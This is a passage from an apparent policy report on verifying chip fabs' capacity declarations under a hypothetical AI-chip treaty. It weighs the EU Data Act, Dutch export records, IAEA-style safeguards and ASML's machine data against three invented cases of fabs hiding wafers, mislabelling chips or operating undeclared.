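The Act could still help an inspectorate understand scanners elsewhere. Before a sale, the seller must tell a European buyer what data the machine can generate and roughly how much. Before a service contract, the provider must describe the data it expects to obtain and how often it will collect them. According to the *Data sharing guidelines* of ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, users must also be told of any trade secrets in the accessible data and who holds them. ASML sells the same models in Europe and Asia, so inspectors could learn from documents shared by a European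 chipmaker whether ASML expects to receive dose settings, recipe names or mask identifiers. ASML's public material leaves this unclear.

The Act may also make an inspectorate's work harder. European users can demand the data that ASML readily obtains from their machines, along with whatever they need to interpret it. If @lithos_graphein is right that fabs cannot read much of what their scanners record, European fabs may now learn to, which would make it easier to forge records convincingly. ASML can refuse if it shows that revealing a trade secret would very probably cause it serious economic damage.

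### What ASML could volunteer

ASML is freest to disclose facts about its own business. Its 2026 paper for Washington gave total numbers of EUV machines, and it could also publish the number of DUV scanners it serviced in each country over the past year. Customers would probably accept that.

By contrast, ASML would normally need Intel's agreement under the Data Act to share wafer counts identified as coming from the Irish fab. The Act does not apply to voluntary data-sharing arrangements between private and public bodies, so ASML might argue that it did not cover a deal with the Dutch government. Intel could reply that it had never agreed to any such arrangement.

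A chipmaker elsewhere would have to rely on its contract and trade-secret law to protect its data, or cut the link to ASML. It would have good reason to cut the link if ASML were deciding case by case what to tell governments, because it could not predict the next disclosure. ASML has denied ever offering to act on a government's behalf, so it is unlikely to volunteer customers' data. Even if it did, an inspectorate could not rely on voluntary disclosures, because ASML could leave out awkward facts or stop publishing at any time.

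### What the Dutch government could order

The Dutch government already has strong powers over export records. EU rules require exporters of controlled goods to keep detailed records for at least five years. National authorities can demand information about any transaction and may have the power to enter the exporter's premises. The government could therefore demand the model, buyer and destination of each scanner exported under licence, including those sent to China, and ASML would have little ground for refusing.

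These files would have gaps, though. A scanner sent from Veldhoven to Ireland stays inside the EU, so it normally needs no export licence. ASML also has factories in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and parts sent from there to a nearby fab don't have to pass through Dutch customs. Export licences also don't record wafer counts, which go from the fab to ASML.

The government could attach conditions to new licences, such as a yearly report confirming that the scanner is still at its declared address. That would do little about the hundreds of immersion scanners already in China.

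The Data Act lets public bodies demand data in cases of "exceptional need". The government might use this power to get operating data, but it suits an inspectorate poorly. The need must be limited in time, whereas verification would go on for years. Outside an emergency, the public body must also have a specific task laid down in law and must have exhausted every other means of getting the data, including trying to buy it. An international inspectorate could not make the request itself, although a Dutch ministry could pass the data to an outside organisation to which it had publicly delegated technical inspections.

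Even this power may soon be limited almost entirely to public emergencies, under proposed changes summarised in *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next step is negotiation with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

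A Dutch law written for this purpose would be more reliable. The Data Act does not limit national powers over security and customs, and its rules on public bodies' requests do not affect legal duties to report or to demonstrate compliance. The Dutch parliament could therefore require ASML to hand over any wafer counts it receives from fabs anywhere in the world.

Foreign governments might try to stop the data from reaching ASML. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. Chinese rules also require a security assessment before a company sends "important" data abroad. These rules apply to SMIC, foreign-owned fabs in China and ASML's Chinese subsidiary. As written, they may not cover files already in Veldhoven, but Beijing could punish the subsidiary or prohibit further transfers. ASML warns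 investors that countermeasures against export controls could expose it to conflicting regulations and legal liability.

Of the four routes, a Dutch order for operating data would probably drive away the most customers. A foreign chipmaker would gain nothing from the disclosure, and its own government would have had no say in it. The chipmaker could easily disconnect its machines, which would also deprive ASML of the data it uses for repairs. The order would at least spare ASML blame for choosing to inform on its customers.

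### Consent written into a treaty

A treaty could instead oblige each member state to require its chipmakers to instruct ASML to send certain records to the inspectorate. The chipmaker's consent would remove most objections based on contracts and its own trade secrets. The treaty would have to list the records precisely, such as serial numbers, service dates and monthly wafer counts, because chipmakers would resist a general permission to copy ASML's files.

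European chipmakers already have a right to do something similar. The Data Act requires a data holder to send readily available data to a third party if the user asks. The data must be of the same quality as the holder's own and, where feasible, sent continuously. This would help an inspectorate because ASML would send its own copy, which the fab could not edit on the way, although the fab would still decide which data reached ASML.

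The Act would need some adaptation. It defines a recipient of data as someone acting in the course of a trade, business or profession, which does not fit an inspectorate well. The recipient must also delete the data once they are no longer needed for the agreed purpose, unless the user agrees otherwise. Inspectors may want to compare several years of counts, so the treaty should set the retention period rather than let it depend on the agreement of a chipmaker under suspicion.

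ASML could still object to revealing its own trade secrets, and the proposed amendments would give it another reason to object. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) would let a data holder refuse to share data when trade secrets were at high risk of reaching countries with weak legal protection. That might let ASML refuse an inspectorate that employed people from many countries. ASML would have a much better case for withholding sensor readings than wafer counts, which would reveal little about how a scanner works.

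A state could block this route by refusing to join. ASML should then pass on nothing about how that state's fabs operate, because doing so would give chipmakers there a strong reason to disconnect their machines. China might refuse to accept figures from a company in a US-aligned state. Sending the Chinese government and the fab a copy of what the inspectorate receives would let them challenge errors, but would not persuade them that ASML had reported a disputed figure honestly.

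Under the treaty, a fab that cut the link would have to provide its counts another way, perhaps through a sealed counter or more frequent inspections. Disconnecting would mean losing remote repairs and would no longer keep the fab's output secret, so most chipmakers would probably stay connected.

### How the IAEA protects industrial secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency has worked with this kind of consent for half a century. Its standard safeguards agreement, published in 1972, obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to ask for only the minimum information it needs. The agency may not give what it learns to other states or to companies, and its own staff see the details only if their duties require it. States can object to individual inspectors and can keep especially sensitive design documents on their own premises, as long as inspectors can return to reread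 them.

Uranium enrichment plants are probably the closest nuclear equivalent of a fab, because their centrifuges are commercially valuable and dangerous to copy. In the early 1980s, the countries building such plants, including the Netherlands, agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times a year. Inspectors look for signs that the operator has rearranged the plant to produce weapons-grade uranium, which doesn't require them to learn how a centrifuge works inside.

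Under similar rules, the imaginary fab with ten EUV scanners would send the inspectorate its serial numbers and monthly wafer counts. Its recipes, mask records and list of layers would stay in a locked room at the fab. If inspectors doubted that the process had 28 EUV layers, they would read the list there and report only whether the claim was true. The fab could cover its screens and masks during a visit but could not stop inspectors from counting scanners.

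The IAEA also uses exporters' records. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have signed since 1997, governments report exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, and the importing state has to confirm a shipment if the agency asks. The Netherlands could report scanner exports in the same way, under an arrangement that the chipmaker's government would have accepted in advance.

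The agency's record on secrecy is mixed. Its restricted reports on Iran regularly reach journalists, and Iran has accused it of leaking. But A. Q. Khan, who later worked on Pakistan's bomb, was employed by a Dutch contractor, not the agency, when he committed perhaps the most damaging theft of centrifuge designs in the 1970s. ASML's staff and computers, which already hold data from many fabs, may likewise be a bigger risk to chipmakers than a small inspectorate.

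Wafer counts also differ from nuclear accounts because traders could profit from them, though only while the counts are recent. An inspectorate could reduce that risk by receiving the counts three months late. But a fab hiding 15,440 wafers a month, as in the earlier example, would have started 46,320 undeclared wafers before the first counts arrived. Because wafers spend months in production, many of them might still be in the fab.

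### Totals and yes-or-no answers

Whichever legal route the inspectorate used, ASML could keep the counts and release only totals or answers to fixed questions, which might be all the inspectorate needs.

National totals can reveal individual companies' data. Samsung and SK Hynix own nearly all the EUV scanners in South Korea. If ASML published the country's total monthly passes, each company could subtract its own and estimate how busy the other had been. A total would also be a poor check on either company's declaration, because errors in the two declarations could cancel out.

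An inspectorate can use yes-or-no answers to check a single fab, but it must not be free to invent the questions, because a series of them could reveal almost the exact number of passes the fab's scanners made. Ten NXE:3800E scanners at full speed could make at most 1,584,000 passes in a 30-day month. An inspector could ask whether the true count was above half that figure, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Ten answers would narrow the count to a range of about 1,550 passes.

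The treaty should therefore specify one question, such as whether ASML's count is within 5 per cent of the number of passes the fab declared. A yes would confirm the declaration and reveal little else. But a fab that declared 1,108,800 passes could hide another 55,440 without changing the answer. At 20 passes per wafer, that is 2,772 wafers a month, or nearly 175,000 candidate AI chips. With a margin of half a per cent, the fab could hide only about 277 wafers. The smaller margin seems reasonable, since the two records cover the same passes and comparing them doesn't depend on estimates of layers or speed.

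ASML would also need a third answer, "cannot tell", for months with missing files. Otherwise its staff would have to guess, and a fab could deliberately lose a file to benefit from the guess. A fab that often received this answer could expect an inspection.

This route's weakness is its reliance on ASML to answer honestly. Answering "no" would mean accusing a customer that might be spending billions of euros a year, so ASML's staff might be tempted to give it the benefit of the doubt. Penalties for false answers would help, as would auditors who checked a random sample of answers against the original records. ASML could also give the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each month's files, a short code calculated from their contents. The code would not reveal the counts, provided ASML mixed in a secret random number before calculating it. If auditors later opened the files, they could recalculate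 the code to see whether anybody had changed the files.

This arrangement would give chipmakers the least reason to disconnect, because an honest fab's counts would leave ASML only when auditors sampled them. If the answer was "no", inspectors could examine the full records at the fab, under rules like the IAEA's. A chipmaker could still block the check by cutting the link, so yes-or-no answers would work best under a treaty that required chipmakers to supply the missing counts by other means.

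## A capacity declaration checked line by line

If a treaty gave inspectors access to ASML's records, they could check all five lines of a capacity declaration: the fab's site, its scanners, its installed capacity, its actual wafer starts and its products. The kinds of record discussed below exist today, but the inspectorate, the three fabs and their false claims are invented.

### Five lines against four kinds of record

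The table assumes that ASML delivered the fab's scanners, connects to them and services them. "Strong" means that the record could almost settle by itself whether the declared line is true. "Partial" means that inspectors would also need other evidence. Location records include deliveries and relocations, and bills include per-pulse charges and upgrade orders.

| Line | Location records | Machine data | Service records | Bills |
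|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Site | Strong: deliveries go to a named building | Partial: data come through one fab's appliance | Strong: engineers work there | Partial: head office may pay |
| 2. Machines | Strong: lists serial numbers | Partial: covers connected scanners only | Strong: engineers handle each scanner | Partial: covers scanners under contract |
| 3. Installed capacity | Partial: gives models, not present speeds | Partial: gives speeds, not passes per wafer | Partial: shows upgrades and breakdowns | Partial: shows upgrades bought |
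| 4. Actual wafer starts | None: a delivered scanner may be idle | Partial: counts passes, not starts | Partial: worn parts suggest heavy use | Partial: pulses suggest passes |
| 5. Products | None: one scanner prints both kinds of chip | Partial: field sizes and mask names | None: circuits are too small to see | None: a pulse costs the same for any chip |

Only four of the twenty pairings are strong, and all four concern the scanners' location. Even these ratings depend on ASML's involvement. When an owner maintains a used DUV scanner alone, the location records are rated partial and the other three columns are rated none.

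A strong rating also applies only to what the chipmaker has declared. ASML's delivery list could confirm that a fab has the ten scanners declared on line 2, but it could not rule out an eleventh bought from a dealer.

### When two records disagree

If ASML delivered twelve scanners to a fab but has service records for only ten, the other two are probably still in crates. Inspectors should keep those two on line 2, because the fab could install them later, but leave them out of line 3 for now.

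Upgrades can cause a disagreement over line 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, the NXE:3800E entered the market at 195 wafers an hour, and owners can upgrade it to 230. With ten of these scanners, 90 per cent availability and 20 passes per wafer, a fab could start 63,180 wafers a month at the lower speed and 74,520 at the higher one. A chipmaker that upgraded its scanners but kept declaring the old figure would understate its capacity by 11,340 wafers a month. The upgrade would show up in the order, the engineer's report and the shorter exposure times in the log.

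People can disagree about a machine's capacity in good faith. ASML rates the EXE:5200B at 175 wafers an hour, but van Gerven reports that it reached 135 in acceptance testing, which is 23 per cent less. A chipmaker could defend either figure, so the declaration form would have to state which speed to use, and at what dose.

Availability causes similar confusion. Cacouris says average uptime above 99 per cent is common for DUV light sources when it is based on the time that service work takes. In the invented week of state logs, the scanner was available only 87 per cent of the time, but the log included every kind of downtime, so both figures could describe the same machine.

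Service visits can also fall without a drop in wafer output. Silicon Semiconductor describes a laser upgrade from Cymer that lengthened the time between services by 33 per cent. A fab that used to need twelve visits a year would need nine for the same output. An inspector who saw only the visits might conclude that production had fallen by a quarter, and would need the wafer count to correct the mistake.

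A chipmaker's published results offer another comparison, though a coarse one. SMIC's utilisation rose from 93.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 97.3 per cent in the third, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC calculates utilisation by dividing the wafers it produced by its own estimate of its capacity, so its scanners could be productive for far less than 97 per cent of the week. It also combines all its fabs and counts wafers in 200-millimetre equivalents, which put its capacity at about 1.12 million a month. If one fab hid 13,860 full-sized wafers a month, that would be about 31,000 of these equivalents, which is less than 3 per cent of the total and smaller than the rise in SMIC's utilisation that quarter.

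### An EUV fab that leaves out a quarter of its wafers

The fab described earlier, with ten NXE:3800E scanners, starts 55,440 wafers a month, and each wafer needs 20 EUV passes. Suppose it declares its site, scanners and capacity correctly but reports only 41,580 starts. The 13,860 wafers it leaves out are a quarter of its output.

The discrepancy would appear first in ASML's wafer count. After one month it would stand at 1,108,800 passes, a third more than the 831,600 that the declared wafers need. Use of the immersion scanners in the same fab would also be a third higher than the declaration implies, and if the fab pays for their lasers by the pulse, that month's laser bill would be a third higher too. The excess would take much longer to show in the number of EUV collectors used. At the lifetime assumed earlier, the fab would use about 53 a year instead of the 40 its declaration implies,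 but collector lifetimes vary too much for 13 extra collectors to support an accusation.

The chipmaker could again claim extra layers. If the process needed 27 passes instead of 20, the declaration would fit the count almost exactly.

Inspectors should therefore watch the ratio of passes to declared starts. Ordinary changes in business hardly affect it in the long run, because a busier fab has more of both. If a fab began to cheat halfway through the year, its ratio would climb from 20 to nearly 27 with no new process to explain it. But a fab that lied from its first declaration would have a steady ratio and look like an honest fab whose chips have more layers. ASML's counts from before the agreement could help detect this, if inspectors could compare them with the output the chipmaker reported to its customers at the time.

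Once inspectors have established the 20 passes, the chipmaker can still attribute extra passes to rework and test wafers. If inspectors accept 2 per cent for rework and let tests make up 10 per cent of all passes, a fab that did almost no rework or testing could hide about 6,500 wafers a month, or 12 per cent of its true output. If it understated its output by a quarter, about 7,300 wafers a month would still be unexplained. Real tests would use up some of the allowance, so most fabs could hide less.

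The best innocent explanations would again be heavy testing in a new fab or a recent cut in wafer starts, though the cut would be a plausible explanation for at most about six months.

Records of the fab's blank wafer purchases would be the most useful addition to ASML's evidence. Each wafer start uses one blank wafer, however many layers the chip has, so inspectors would no longer have to rely on the number of passes. The hidden wafers would come to 166,320 a year, or more than 6,600 boxes of 25. A few specialised companies make most of the world's 300-millimetre wafers, and a chipmaker would find their sales records much harder to alter than its own.

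Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether the raw materials for chips are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. This doubt is a good objection to using wafer sales to find secret fabs, since every kind of chip needs wafers. It matters less here because inspectors already know about the fab and only want to find out how many wafers it used.

The fab could still draw on a stockpile. If it used up one month's stock over a year, it could start about 8 per cent more wafers than it received, or about 4 per cent more if it spread that stock over two years. It might also say that the extra blanks were for tests, so inspectors would have to see some of the used test wafers, or the invoices from companies that polish them for reuse.

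The fab's production records would be more detailed, because they trace each lot from machine to machine. But the company that wrote the declaration also controls those records. They would be most useful for choosing which wafers to follow through the fab. Electricity bills would help least, because a fab has to filter its cleanroom air and cool its machines even when output falls.

### A DUV fab that calls its AI chips phone chips

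A chipmaker could make undeclared chips without hiding any wafers, by lying about what is on them. Suppose a fab with ten immersion scanners starts 22,500 wafers a month, at 66 immersion passes each, and declares every scanner and every wafer. It reports that all the wafers carry phone chips measuring 13 by 8 millimetres, but 7,500 of them carry AI processors of 814 square millimetres each. If each of those 7,500 wafers holds 63 candidate chips and one in five works, the fab makes 94,500 undeclared AI chips a month.

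Lines 1 to 4 are true, so they would pass every check. ASML's bills and service records would look normal even if all 22,500 wafers carried AI processors.

Machine data might hint at whether a lot contains large chips. EEJournal reports that SmartPulse, the tool for monitoring Cymer's lasers, records data for each field, so inspectors might learn how many fields the scanner printed on each wafer. A phone-chip wafer is worth printing right up to its edge, because a field that the edge cuts off can still hold several whole small chips. When one large chip fills the field, a cut-off field yields no usable chip. A lot with fewer fields per wafer may therefore contain large chips. But fabs often print the unusable fields anyway, because an evenly patterned wafer is easier to polish, and a fab hiding large chips would have a strong reason to do the same.

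Mask identifiers are more promising, if ASML receives them. They could reveal that a fab declaring one product was using two separate sets of masks, which would probably be the first sign in ASML's files that the chipmaker had lied. The chipmaker could avoid this mismatch by declaring two phone chips.

A change in the declared mix of products would not mean much either. Smartphones provided 14.3 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5 per cent a year earlier, 凤凰网 reports. None of the five categories in the company's breakdown is for AI chips. An inspector who treated a seven-point shift as suspicious would have to question SMIC about what may be an ordinary change in demand.

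"AI chip" also needs a definition. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a note by two stockbroking analysts, describes strong demand for chips that support AI hardware, such as power-management chips and specialised memory. SMIC has been moving capacity from phone and consumer chips to these. They may end up in AI servers, but they don't do the main work of an AI processor. A treaty would cover many of them if it defined AI chips by the customer's business, but not if it defined them by performance.

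If inspectors found large chips, the fab might say that they were processors for network equipment and that a clerk had entered the wrong category. That would be believable for a few lots. The fab could also claim that it printed whatever the customer sent and never knew the purpose. That is harder to accept, because the companies that make advanced chips can see a great deal of their customers' designs, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out.

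The best addition in this case would be a surprise visit to examine finished wafers. The lines between chips are visible to the naked eye, so an inspector with a ruler could tell a wafer with 63 large chips from one with about 600 small ones. With a third of the wafers carrying AI processors, a random sample of ten would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. If the fab put AI processors on only 2 per cent of its wafers, or 450 a month, inspectors would need to examine about 114 wafers for a 90 per cent chance of finding one.

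The fab might claim that the lots inspectors wanted had left that morning. To address a similar problem at data centres, Baker suggests requiring operators to keep chips on site for a minimum period. A fab could similarly be required to record the product in each finished lot and then hold the lot for three days, so that it commits to the record before it knows which lots the inspectors will choose.

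If the designer had split the AI processor into pieces the size of a phone chip, measuring the chips with a ruler would not be enough. Specialists would have to take a few chips apart and estimate their performance, or compare them with the design files. Scher and Thiergart propose checking randomly chosen chips against their designs to confirm that agreed safeguards are present. The same procedure would show whether a "phone chip" was really part of an AI processor.

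A mask inventory would be a good second choice. It would show inspectors which products the fab could print, including any missing from the sample. But the masks carry the customer's complete layout, so chipmakers would resist a mask inspection more strongly than a check with a ruler.

### An undeclared fab with second-hand scanners

The third fab does not appear on line 1. Its owner bought five used immersion scanners through dealers, hired engineers to maintain them and never contacted ASML. Each scanner can process 275 wafers an hour, but without ASML's help the fab keeps them productive only half the time. Together, the five scanners make 495,000 passes a month, enough for 7,500 wafers at 66 passes each. With the same chip and yield as the previous fab, this one too would produce 94,500 AI chips a month.

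This is probably the least likely of the three cases, since Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible for now. The chips in the example would be some way behind the frontier, but making them would still require people with rare experience. Keeping the scanners running would also be hard. If they failed at the rate assumed earlier for China's scanners and engineers fixed 80% of the faults, about three of the fab's five scanners would still be working after a year.

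ASML's first sign of trouble would be losing contact with five scanners at their previous owners' fabs. It also loses contact with machines for many innocent reasons, such as when owners store them, scrap them or take over the maintenance themselves. Suppose, using an invented rate, that ASML loses contact with 3 per cent of its 5,000 machines every year. That would be 150 machines, and chance alone could easily move the total by a dozen, so five more would not stand out, though about 25 might.

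Inspectors could narrow the search to immersion scanners. At the same rate, about ten of the 343 that ASML reportedly delivered to China would go quiet in a normal year. Fifteen would be worth investigating but would not prove anything. Inspectors could ask each former owner to produce the machine or name its buyer, then ask the buyer the same. ASML's second-quarter results show that it sold 12 used machines in the first quarter of 2026 and five in the second, and it should at least know who bought those. Machines resold through several dealers would be harder to trace, and there would be no such trail for Nikon or Chinese-made scanners.

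Ordering a spare part might later reveal the fab. Each scanner would wear out a laser discharge chamber in about ten months, based on the laser figures used earlier. If the fab ordered a new chamber from Cymer, Cymer might notice that it had last serviced that laser at another address. A careful owner would avoid this by buying refurbished chambers from another supplier.

Once found, the owner could say that the fab made ordinary chips for cars and that nobody had told it to register. That would be true of many fabs. In 2023 ASML said most of the DUV machines it supplied to Chinese customers were for less advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)*.

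A treaty could remove this excuse by requiring every site with an immersion scanner to register, whatever it makes. The American Enterprise Institute similarly argues that export controls should depend on what a machine can do, not on what its buyer says it is for. Under the registration rule, the fab's failure to register would itself be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove that it had made AI chips. The drawback is that many more sites would have to register, most of them of no interest to the inspectorate.

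Suppliers' records can also expose a false explanation. Baker recounts that Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A fab that claimed to make simple car chips would similarly struggle to explain why it had bought the extra etching and deposition machines that multipatterning requires.

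Records from other equipment makers would help more than any other addition. A fab with five scanners probably needs more than a hundred other machines, and hiding where they all came from would be much harder than buying five scanners discreetly. An address that had received coating, etching and measuring machines but was missing from line 1 would be worth visiting.

The US House Select Committee on the CCP has already made a comparison of this kind. It found that five restricted Chinese companies were among the 30 biggest customers of all five equipment makers it examined between 2022 and 2024, SpaceWar reports. But these were large companies that were already well known. To find a secret fab, inspectors would need delivery addresses and would have to allow for front companies.

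If a government backed the fab and could supply it with machines from its own industry, foreign companies might have no record of it. Satellites might still find the building. Assuming each wafer took 1,500 kilowatt-hours to make, the fab would draw about 16 megawatts on average, and Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws about 10. But inspectors couldn't tell from a satellite picture or an electricity bill whether the fab was making AI chips or car chips. They would probably depend on a tip from an intelligence agency or an employee, as the IAEA often has.

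A tip would be little use without the right to visit. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, inspectors can request a special inspection of a suspect site, but Baker found that in practice they first need credible evidence of a violation, and that such inspections are rare. The agency did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that news reports described as a reactor. An AI treaty would need a lower threshold, such as allowing inspectors a fixed number of visits a year without giving reasons.

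The length of notice before an inspection would matter less for this fab than for the one with the false phone chips. The IAEA's Additional Protocol cut the notice for some inspections at declared sites from 24 hours to two. Someone could carry a set of masks out of a fab in two hours, but removing five scanners would take days.
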